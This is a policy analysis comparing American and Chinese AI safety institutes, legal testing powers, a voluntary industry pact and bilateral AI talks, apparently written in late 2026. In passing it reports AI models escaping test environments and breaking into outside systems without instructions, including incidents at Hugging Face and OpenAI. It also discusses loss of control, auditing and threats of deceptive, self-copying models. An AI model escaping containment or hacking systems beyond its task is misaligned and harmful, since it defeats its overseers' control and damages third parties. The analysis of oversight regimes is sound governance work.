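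Despite these limits, the association's experts have warned publicly about severe risks. Andrew Yao and Xue Lan helped write a 2024 article in the journal *Science* that warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". Xue also signed two of the three statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety that Singer and colleagues counted, and led the drafting of a paper in which several Chinese institutions called AI safety a global public good. In 2023 Zeng Yi signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

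These warnings do not defy the party, whose own leaders talk about the dangers of AI. The official summary of the Politburo's April 2025 study session mentioned "unprecedented risks and challenges". But Zeng signed his statement almost two years earlier, when Chinese regulators were mainly concerned with keeping politically sensitive content out of AI products, so he was not just repeating the official line. He seems to have faced no punishment for it, since he still sits on a high-level national committee on AI governance.

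A better test of independence is whether members will criticise a particular Chinese company or ministry. Members do sometimes name companies. According to ChinAI, researchers at Peking University found that a short prompt about "the distance between two paths in a tree" could make DeepSeek's R1 reason endlessly. CAICT and the Chinese company Ant Group also tested R1 and reported that 6% of its reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, which they called a new type of content security risk.

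Neither finding was politically awkward. The endless reasoning was a technical fault, and the Chinese state wants testers to look for content security problems. CAICT leaves most of its results anonymous, possibly because of censorship. Another possible reason is that it needs the companies it recruits through the industry alliance to volunteer their models, and may have to promise them discretion in return. The US center keeps most of its results on American models confidential, and may have made companies the same promise.

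In their warnings, Yao, Xue and Zeng do not accuse any Chinese ministry of doing too little. They could be saying so in private, and scholars who advise the government may think private advice works better. The American interventions became known because officials talked to reporters, a senator wrote an open letter and a nonprofit went to court. A similar order to CAICT or the Shanghai laboratory would be much less likely to become public, so the lack of such reports about China is weak evidence that its testers are freer than American ones.

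## What does each government do about frontier risk outside its institute?

Both governments do more about AI outside their institutes than inside them, but much of that work has little to do with frontier risk. The US National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have dangerous hacking abilities, though developers choose whether to hand over unreleased ones. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can keep a chatbot from the public, but it mainly tests for unlawful, discriminatory or politically unwelcome content. Neither government is known to require developers to test for loss of control.

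An institute can be a poor guide to what its government does. Someone who judged American nuclear safety by one small office in the Commerce Department would miss the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses every commercial reactor. If either government had a similar regulator for AI, outsiders could learn very little about that government's commitment from the size and powers of its institute.

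### The executive order of June 2026

The nearest American candidate is the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave it a central role in testing frontier models.

The order gave the Treasury secretary, the secretary of war (the administration's title for the defence secretary) and the homeland security secretary 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities and choose a threshold. The secretary of war was to act through the NSA's director, and the homeland security secretary through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The NSA's director then decides which models cross the threshold and become "covered frontier models".

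A company whose new model is unusually good at finding flaws in software can ask the government whether the model qualifies. If it does, the company can give the agencies access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as banks or power companies that need time to repair their systems. The government helps choose the partners. If the agencies get the model on 1 March, the partners on 31 March and the public on 30 April, the government has access 60 days before the public does.

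An earlier draft would have asked for access up to 90 days ahead, according to a Politico report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026). Before Trump signed, officials cut the maximum to 30 days.

The company does not have to hand over its model, and the order bars using this system to create a compulsory licence or approval for new models. However, the company cannot refuse the label. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). He is right about the secrecy, but the order attaches no duty to the label, so a company can legally ignore it.

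The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects on more practical grounds that the NSA both sets the threshold and judges which models cross it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. The federation wants research centres that already do secret work for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to act as outside assessors. These centres take no money from the developers they would assess. This would slow the process a little, but give officials a second opinion without making the tests public.

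The order never names the US center and leaves it very little to do. The three officials must consult the commerce secretary, through NIST's director, while they design the system, but neither is among the people the NSA's director consults before designating a model. According to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), the center and the NSA had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April, while CISA did not. Two months later, Trump gave CISA a leading part in testing such models and the center's parent agency a consulting role.

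This was probably deliberate. The month before, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) took the plans as a sign that the administration wanted intelligence agencies to lead on testing. But the order did not cancel the center's agreements with developers, so the center could keep testing models for hacking ability alongside the NSA.

The testing system covers only hacking, not biological or chemical weapons or models that act against their developers' wishes. The order also tells the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but when a model breaks in without instructions, there may be no such person. Private plaintiffs have tried to hold the developer responsible instead. After the break-in at Hugging Face, a class action in California argued that the model's autonomy did not excuse OpenAI, as Duball reported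 in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw the order and a national security memorandum signed four days later as a move towards a "more cautious, custodial stance". That is a fair description compared with January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's order. But caution was only part of the aim, since the memorandum also directed defence and intelligence agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay.

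The White House met its deadline, finishing its framework for testing AI models by 1 August, but would not disclose when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the text was still secret on 10 September.

The White House also told developers in August that the programme would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. This is a serious gap because a warning before release matters more for open models. A company can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards after a bad test, but it cannot recall copies of an open one. Many of the best open models are Chinese, and their developers might have declined to take part anyway, but American companies release open models too.

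### What the intelligence and energy agencies test

"We want access to all the models," Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told an industry event in August (Defense One, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026). He did not name any companies or say whether any had given the NSA an unreleased model. "Access" could also mean using a model in the agency's own work.

The NSA judges whether AI models are too good at hacking, but it also has reason to want that ability for itself. According to a New York Times report cited by Defense One, it was already using versions of Mythos experimentally to test the defences of American military networks and to look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Its staff are good testers because they know better than almost anyone what a capable attacker needs, but they could be reluctant to recommend delaying or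 weakening a tool they want to use.

According to the same article, parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during an export control dispute between Anthropic and the administration. The administration later lifted the restrictions. Washington therefore has at least one way to interfere with a frontier model without the developer's consent. Export controls are a clumsy tool for this, since they are designed to control what leaves the country, and here they disrupted the work of the government's own testers.

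The NSA's testing predates Trump's June 2026 order. In a national security memorandum in October 2024, President Biden asked the NSA to develop fast classified tests of models' hacking abilities, and the Energy Department to do the same for nuclear and radiological risks. The US AISI was to lead unclassified testing. Trump's order built on this division of labour and put the NSA in charge of a formal threshold.

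The Energy Department is well suited to testing AI models for nuclear risk because its National Nuclear Security Administration looks after America's nuclear weapons. Ordinary testers could not lawfully see the documents needed to check a model's description of a bomb component. The agency began assessing Anthropic's models in 2024. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that the two had built a filter to separate dangerous nuclear conversations from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors. Anthropic said the filter sorted conversations correctly 96% of the time in early tests.

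The filter is better evidence of concern about frontier risk than most of what the US center has published since 2025. Government experts examined an American model for a catastrophic danger, and its developer, Anthropic, changed the product as a result. But Anthropic took part by choice, and the nuclear agency had no known power to make a less willing developer do the same.

Congress has put some testing into law, but only for the government's own use of AI. According to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*, a summary of part of the 2026 defence act, the intelligence agencies' chief AI officer must set testing standards for publicly available models that the agencies run on classified systems, and those standards must take risk into account. Unlike the June order, this law will last until Congress changes it, but it places no duty on developers.

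### A "morally binding" pact

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives, from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The White House presented it the same day as the executive order on the term "Super Intelligence", and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

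Each company promised to adopt strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to review the auditor's reports. Duball adds that the controls should "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of models and give staff enough authority to stop the models from hacking into systems. The pact comes much closer to addressing loss of control than the June order does, because it mentions alignment.

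However, the auditors report to the company. If an auditor found that a model had tried to escape its test environment, it would tell the board committee, and nothing in the published terms would require the company to tell the government or delay the model. Trump called the pact "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. In November the administration still had not explained how it would check that the companies kept their promises, according to the Associated Press story on ABC News.

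The pact required little new action from the companies. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that they were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. The pact required even less of the government. At another event that day, Trump promised never to stifle AI's growth and declined to support calls for "guardrails".

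Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, defended the pact because it leaves companies room to innovate, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia was wary of putting "so much faith in self-policing" when better models would make hacking incidents more harmful. Jia's worry matters more for frontier risk, because a company has more incentive to ignore its own auditor as its model becomes more valuable.

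The pact could still be a first step. It says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations," and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called it a start. But House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that new technology had "rendered obsolete" an earlier set of principles from a House task force, and that agreement on legislation was hard to reach. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, developers would face audits much like those in the pact, with legal consequences for refusing.

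### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days later, Trump announced a task force on AI. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition, would lead it. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

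The Force's members are more senior than those the US center could attract, and they include one of the officials whom the June order made responsible for frontier models. That could help the Force settle disputes between agencies. Its stated aim, though, is to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). It plans to consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, among others (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

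None of these accounts mentions testers, a budget or new legal powers. By November, the White House had formally established the Force, and Trump had asked his council of scientific advisers for a report on AI's risks. The report could matter if it covered loss of control and officials acted on it. Until then, the Force mainly shows that AI has become important to the White House, and a president could give AI that much attention for economic reasons alone.

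### How China registers a chatbot

China, unlike the United States, legally requires a finished chatbot to pass a government check before its release to the public. The requirement comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in 2023. The measures took effect that August and apply to services that generate text, images, sound or video for the public in mainland China. They exempt research and models that a developer does not offer to that public.

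A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a safety assessment and must file details of its algorithm. In practice this covers general-purpose chatbots. The developer tests the model or hires someone to do it, then sends the results to the CAC's provincial office along with the test questions, blocked keywords and information about the training data. Provincial officials review the file and can put their own questions to the model, but the CAC in Beijing makes the final decision. Companies that build an app on someone else's registered model go through a simpler process.

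The CAC had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024. It can demand explanations of a service's data and algorithms after launch, and regulators can order a company to suspend a service. They use these powers. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse, the CAC announced action against more than 3,500 AI products. The campaign's targets included unregistered services and apps that digitally undress people in photographs.

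Chinese developers therefore have to take the CAC more seriously than any American developer has to take the US center. If the CAC tested for frontier risk, CnAISDA's lack of power would hardly matter.

### What the registration tests cover

The tests follow *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document that the standards committee TC260 published in February 2024. It lists 31 risks in five groups and became the basis of a national standard in 2025.

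| Group | Risks listed | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography, false information |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, sex, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaking trade secrets |
| Violations of people's rights | 7 | Privacy, reputation, physical and mental health |
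| Unreliability in sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate answers in medical services |

The group with the political risks, which covers violations of socialist values, contains 8 of the 31 risks on the list. Most governments would want a chatbot to refuse some of these, such as promoting terrorism. But the testing requirements emphasize this group more than its share of the list suggests. The developer needs at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 for each risk in this group and the discrimination group, and at least 20 for each of the other risks. A separate set of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse only has to cover those two groups.

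To pass, a model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 questions. It must refuse at least 95% of a sample of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set of harmless questions. Some of the harmless questions are about China's political system and history, so a developer cannot pass by making the model avoid politics altogether.

None of the 31 risks covers helping people build weapons or attack computer networks, or a model evading human control. A catch-all for other content that the law prohibits might cover a recipe for a nerve agent, and a careful official could test whether a model provides one. Even then, the pass marks would be far too low. A model that refused 95% of requests for the recipe and answered the other 5% usefully would pass, but someone who asked 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one useful answer (1 − 0.95²⁰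 ≈ 0.64).

The document does mention these dangers. Under its general provisions, developers should watch for AI that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and for the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. This was an unusually direct official statement about frontier risk for early 2024. But the document has no test questions or pass mark for any of these risks, so a developer can complete registration without measuring these abilities.

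Registration in China also comes too late for some of the gravest risks. A developer registers a model when it wants to offer it to the public, and research is exempt. A model could therefore break out of its test environment during development, before the CAC had any reason to see it. The American testing system has a similar weakness, because its 30 days of access come shortly before release.

### A safety framework without legal force

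China's most detailed official text on frontier risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which is not binding. TC260 published the first version in September 2024 and a second a year later, both under the CAC's direction. Geopolitechs called the first version a "toolbox" and contrasted it with binding law, which the CAC was no longer rushing to produce.

The framework's 2024 version sorted risks by where they come from. Some are inherent in the technology, such as biased training data. Others arise when people use it, for instance to learn how to make nuclear or chemical weapons. The last group, derivative risks, covers indirect effects on society, including lost jobs, data centers' electricity use and, in an extreme case, AI becoming self-aware and escaping human control.

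The framework's 2025 revision turned general advice into more than thirty measures for different stages of a model's life. For example, it recommends that companies be able to return to an earlier version of a model during development, check outside tools for weaknesses before deployment, and keep logs afterwards. It also recommends kill switches and databases of shared risks. Following this advice would better prepare a developer for a model that misbehaved, but the framework sets no penalty for ignoring it.

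The framework may still influence developers. A Chinese company that wants to stay on good terms with the CAC has reason to follow the framework, and the committee that publishes it also writes the standard used for registration. According to Geopolitechs, the first version laid the groundwork for more detailed rules. By late 2026, however, there was no known sign that registration required kill switches or tests for weapons knowledge.

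China's lawmakers added AI to the Cybersecurity Law in an amendment that took effect on 1 January 2026. The amendment commits the state to stronger monitoring of AI risks and better safety supervision. It provides a legal basis for future rules but sets no specific requirements for developers.

### What Xi meant by "loss of control"

Xi Jinping used the phrase "loss of control" (失控) in his speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that this was his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. He had raised the issue at a Politburo meeting in January, when he was speaking about future technologies in general.

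Chinese officials had used similar language before Xi did in 2026. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, wanted humanity to keep the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments", according to MIRI's collection of Chinese statements. Provincial officials and regulators study Xi's speeches for instructions, so a phrase from him can lead to rules in a way that an ambassador's cannot.

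Arcesati doubts that Xi meant by "control" what Western safety researchers mean. The word can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, suggested a broad meaning that includes preserving human judgement and power as people come to rely on AI. But she saw one hint of concern about flaws in the models themselves in Xi's distinction between "inherent and secondary risks".

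That hint is fairly weak. The phrase closely matches categories in the governance framework, since the Chinese word translated as "secondary" (衍生) can also mean "derivative", so Xi's speechwriters may have been using the regulator's existing vocabulary. The framework's first version also counted ordinary problems, such as biased data, as inherent risks.

Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, gives the same phrase more weight because of its place in the speech. She writes that Chinese leaders used to leave safety until the end, but Xi gave it prominence and called for an early warning system. She thinks China's leaders treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while their models lagged, and now want foreign governments to see that China shares their concerns. She leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic, and whether action will follow.

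Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China is interested in what officials will do more than in what Xi believes. Xi's speech called for new laws, technical systems to monitor risks and emergency-response mechanisms. Schaefer expects more testing of models' abilities before release and stricter limits on what Chinese companies can release. She also noted that Xi repeated China's commitment to open-source AI, which will be hard to reconcile with strict limits if open models become dangerous.

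Her prediction is the most useful of the three because outsiders can check it. By the end of November 2026, there was no clear sign that Beijing had adopted a binding rule on testing for dangerous abilities before release or on responding to an AI emergency. Beijing did have a new safety framework that autumn and was working on export controls. But the previous frameworks were advisory, and Arcesati had pointed out that export restrictions might be more about keeping Chinese know-how at home than about safety.

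Beijing's lack of a new rule by November is only weak evidence that Xi did not mean what he said, because four months is a short time to write technical rules. The 2023 measures took about three months from public draft to final text, but officials already knew how to check for banned content. Tests for deception or weapons knowledge are harder to design, and any pass mark would be open to dispute.

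### Legal power and the risks it covers

When each government's other work is added, the comparison looks quite different from the one between the institutes.

| Risk or power | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Classified NSA tests; voluntary testing by the center | Mentioned in advisory texts; no known registration test |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Voluntary testing by the center | Mentioned in advisory texts; no known registration test |
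| Nuclear weapons | Voluntary work with the Energy Department | Mentioned in the governance framework |
| Loss of control | Voluntary pact with company-hired auditors | Governance framework; Xi's speech |
| Political and other unlawful content | No comparable registration | Compulsory tests before public release |
| Power to keep a model from the public | No clear general power; export controls can restrict access | Yes, for public services in mainland China |

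The Chinese government has a weak institute but strong legal powers. Those powers are little evidence that Beijing takes frontier risk seriously, because a government that cared only about political stability would also have created them. They do make it easier for Beijing to act. The CAC could add tests for biological weapons to the registration standard without a new law or agency, while a compulsory American test would probably need an act of Congress.

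This also makes the gap in China's tests more revealing than the lack of a licensing system in the United States. An American official who wanted binding tests would have to overcome Congress and the president. The CAC already has the power and the developers' attention, and its 2024 technical document lists the relevant dangers. If frontier risk were a high priority, officials would probably have tried at least a simple test by now. The best excuse is that the CAC's expertise is in online content, so it may be waiting for the standards committee's new working group to produce tests it can use.

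In the United States, the NSA has taken over part of the responsibility for hacking tests from the center. The government can probably examine models for this danger better than before, because the NSA has far more money and expertise than the center, an office of two or three dozen people. The NSA's work is secret, so outsiders cannot tell how many models it has tested or whether any company changed a model as a result.

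American capacity to manage other frontier risks does not seem to have moved to other agencies. No agency is known to have taken over the center's biological and chemical tests, which still depend on the same $10 million. The nuclear work began under Biden. Testing for loss of control is now mainly left to the companies and the auditors they choose, and the companies' models have already broken into other people's systems.

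## Do Washington and Beijing use their institutes when they deal with each other?

Neither institute is publicly known to have taken part in official talks between the United States and China. Diplomats and White House staff led the two governments' first AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024. In 2026 trade negotiators took up the subject, and the two presidents agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The next round was due in November 2026, but it is unclear whether it took place.

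Officials who rely on their institute's testers have good reason to send them to meetings about dangerous models, or at least ask their advice beforehand. But outsiders never see the advice, and governments often name only the people who lead a delegation. An institute's apparent absence is therefore weaker evidence about whether officials rely on it than its presence would be.

### The Geneva talks

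American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House's National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. The science and industry ministries, the planning commission and the Cyberspace Administration of China supported it, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

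Both sides called the talks constructive, but they issued no joint statement and agreed on no project. The Americans raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry.

Analysts disagree about what went wrong. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the discussion drifted into politics and trade because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the channel as one for generalists, which did not include the institutions that could test frontier models or had authority over them. The two accounts differ mainly over what counts as technical, since Chhabra and Center specialised in technology policy rather than in testing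 models.

The US AISI was six months old at the time of the Geneva talks, and CnAISDA did not yet exist. Neither analysis mentions the US AISI attending, though both identify only the delegations' leaders.

That November, Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander note that neither leader's restraint depended on the other's, so the affirmation was not a bargain. The Geneva channel ended when Trump returned to office. The Asia Society thinks this was mainly because generalists had staffed it. That may be part of the reason, but the new administration also showed little interest in AI safety talks and cared more about chips. The US center outlasted the change of president, so a channel between technical offices might have had a better chance of surviving.

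### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Washington and Beijing returned to the subject of AI after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model had found previously unknown flaws in software. Trump visited Beijing in mid-May, and on 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House made no formal announcement at the time. Trump told Fox News it was "a little hard to say, 'Let's put on guardrails'" while the countries were competing, though he also said he wanted some.

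Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more definite. He wanted a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists, and expected talks within four to eight weeks, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for trade talks. The official Chinese report, carried in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), mentioned AI in one sentence at the end. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry later called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations.

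Xi made a state visit to the United States later that week, after which the two governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that their statements were nearly the same, but the White House called the technology "SI" and promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese statement said "in November". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts valued its working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

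The foreign ministry seems to have lost the lead it had in Geneva. On 8 October a reporter asked its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. According to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*, she suggested asking the "competent department" but did not name it. The commerce ministry's earlier statement suggests that the trade negotiators were in charge.

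On 10 November Bessent said that Trump's upcoming meeting with Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be difficult without people who test models, and the US center employs some of the few people in the American government who regularly examine unreleased ones.

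Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The next day, Bessent announced that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement's scope is unclear because Bessent referred to "any military decisions" at one point and to major military operations at another. Either version goes further than the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. But the agreement and the Lima statement both concern how armed forces use AI, which is outside the two institutes' usual work.

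Bessent did not describe a separate round of the AI dialogue in those remarks. On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on what the dialogue should discuss next, still gave November as the date of the next round. There was no known official account of such a round by the end of the month. Officials may have met quietly, postponed the meeting, or counted the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange.

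| Date | Meeting | Led for the United States | Led for China | Known part of either institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Geneva talks | Chhabra and Center | Foreign ministry department | None |
| May 2026 | Beijing summit | Trump | Xi | None |
| 20 September 2026 | Trade talks in New York | Bessent | He Lifeng | None |
| 23–25 September 2026 | State visit to the United States | Trump | Xi | None |
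| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen meeting | Trump | Xi | None |
| Due November 2026 | Next round of the AI dialogue | Not announced | Not announced | None |

### How an incident alert might work

The two governments have disclosed very little about the incident channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported in mid-November that they had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

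Suppose an American model escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, and broke into a Chinese bank. The developer would have to notice and tell someone in Washington. An official would have to judge whether the incident was serious enough to report, and staff in Beijing would have to find the damaged systems. Chinese leaders would have to decide whether to believe that nobody had ordered the attack. Xiao Qian, of Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua, has warned that one country could misread a malfunctioning AI system as a deliberate attack by the other. Computer logs that Chinese specialists could examine might help settle whether the attack was deliberate, whereas a phone call from the Treasury would do little.

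The two sides also need a common definition of an incident. Suppose 50 models escape from test environments in each country in a hypothetical year, and in each country five of them reach outside computers and one does serious damage. If Washington reports all 50 escapes and Beijing reports only the damaging one, American officials may wrongly suspect a cover-up, and Chinese officials may wrongly conclude that American models are far more dangerous.

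*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account tied to China's state broadcaster, put this problem first among three possible subjects for the November talks. It proposed that the two countries agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviors amount to a serious loss of control. They could then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen if a government failed to report. The last subject was bringing AI governance into wider US-China exchanges and hearing from more countries. The account often reflects official thinking, but Beijing had not formally adopted this agenda.

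### The international network

The US center once had a clear diplomatic role. The United States hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024 and was the network's first chair. Through the network, the center's staff could talk to foreign testers without waiting for a summit.

The American role shrank after the change of president. Reuters reported that the US delegation to the Paris summit in February 2025 would not include the institute's technical staff, although CnAISDA launched there and several foreign institutes attended. In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The new name drops "safety" and describes the narrower purpose of improving how governments measure what advanced models can do. The US center had gone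 through a similar change six months earlier.

There is no sign that China has joined the network since its founding. China and the network may find measurement easier to discuss than safety, because testers can compare methods without agreeing on regulation. Some contact already happens outside the network, for example at CnAISDA's 2026 workshop, but attending a workshop does not give Chinese testers the regular meetings and joint tests that network members have.

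MacCarthy and Schonander regret China's exclusion and think the talks between Washington and Beijing could eventually grow into a wider network of specialists. They want any such network to stay out of regulation. In their plan, China's new organisation, WAICO, would remain separate.

### Obstacles to direct contact

In March 2025 the US Commerce Department put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a founding member of CnAISDA, on its Entity List. American suppliers need a licence to send goods, software or technology covered by export rules to organisations on the list. The department said that round of listings was meant to keep advanced American technology from helping China's military.

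CnAISDA is a network without staff of its own, so a joint project with it would probably mean working with its members. The Commerce Department, which also houses the US center, has listed one of those members, the academy, as a security concern. The listing does not forbid conversation, and the rules do not cover published research. But a tester at the center would need to consult a lawyer before giving the academy unpublished evaluation software.

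The listing is weak evidence of how Washington regards CnAISDA. It came six weeks after CnAISDA launched, and officials were concerned with computing and military uses. They may not have considered CnAISDA.

American officials also have reason to worry about what China would learn from them. If the center gave Chinese testers its hacking challenges, Chinese developers could train models on them, which would make the models better at hacking and the challenges useless as tests. The center could more safely explain how it runs a test without sharing the tasks. The Asia Society considers hacking an especially sensitive subject because of Chinese operations against American infrastructure. It thinks cooperation is more promising on nuclear and biological risks, because neither government wants dangerous abilities to spread. The Energy Department, which tests Anthropic's models for nuclear risks,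 might be a more useful participant there than the US center.

Access to the models themselves is even less likely. Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Mythos, and MacCarthy and Schonander want both model access and export controls kept out of the talks. Excluding export controls may be difficult while the same officials negotiate over trade, and disputes over AI chips were still unresolved at Shenzhen, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

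Each side could learn about the other from talks, though. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials argued in July that talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials could reason the same way about the United States. If each side attends mainly to learn about the other, both may send intelligence analysts and say very little.

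The US center's own work is another obstacle. The Asia Society believes the center's evaluations of Chinese models make it indispensable to a serious discussion of testing but "politically awkward" as a formal counterpart. Chinese delegates might reasonably wonder whether they were meeting fellow testers or the office that measures how far China lags behind.

### Low standing or ordinary protocol?

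The simplest explanation for the institutes' absence is that presidents bring ministers to summits and trade officials run trade talks. Bessent got the AI portfolio because the dialogue grew out of trade negotiations that Trump had already put him in charge of. Even a technical office that the government valued highly would probably have been missing from the public record of these meetings.

By the reasoning in the earlier worked example, an institute's absence from a leaders' summit is only weak evidence that its government doesn't rely on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 of 100 governments that rely on their institute would leave it out of a summit, and so would 95 of 100 that do not. An observer who starts from even odds should then lower the probability that a government relies on its institute only to about 49% (90 / 185). Absence from a working session on test methods would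 be stronger evidence. If 30 of the 100 governments that rely on their institute would leave it out of that session, and 80 of the 100 others would, the probability should fall to about 27% (30 / 110).

A delegation list for the November round would therefore have been much better evidence than anything the summits produced, but neither government is known to have published one.

The Paris summit is better evidence about the United States than the talks with China are. Foreign institutes attended the summit, which was about AI, but US officials did not bring their own testers. However, the new administration was only three weeks old and had not yet decided what to do with the institute. The choice of the Treasury in 2026 is also some evidence that nobody thought the center was the obvious place to handle the subject, since the Treasury has little background in AI and Bessent's staff is small.

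CnAISDA's absence is understandable, even though its main purpose is to represent China abroad. Its chosen counterparts are AI safety institutions, and a vice-premier would not normally give up a seat to a network of academics. Beijing can also draw on the association's experts without naming it. Fu Ying, one of its founders, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026. There is no evidence that she or her colleagues briefed He Lifeng, but officials would have little reason to publicise such a briefing.

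### What the technical bodies would have to do

The Asia Society calls the main problem an "expertise-authority gap". In both countries, the people who know most about testing models lack power over their release, while the agencies with that power have less testing experience. It expects any lasting arrangement to take a year or two and to work on several levels. Expert bodies would compare evaluations, and diplomats and security officials would supervise those bodies and decide what to do with the results. The experts would need to use the same terms, define thresholds for dangerous abilities, and have enough official backing for the other side to rely on what they say.

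MacCarthy and Schonander propose a more modest plan, in which specialists from government agencies would meet regularly to share testing protocols and ways of making models safer, without trading concessions. They borrow the word "parallel" from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment to mean that each government would act on what it learned for its own reasons, whatever the other did. They also want senior officials and technical experts in the same delegation, to avoid a repeat of the Geneva meeting. Paul Triolo, whose work the Asia Society analysis draws on, would go further and have the two governments define red lines for dangers such as AI-enabled hacking and biological weapons.

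The modest version looks more achievable because neither institute could enforce a red line at home. But it would do less about a developer that ignored a warning, and regular meetings can continue for years without leading to changes in any model.

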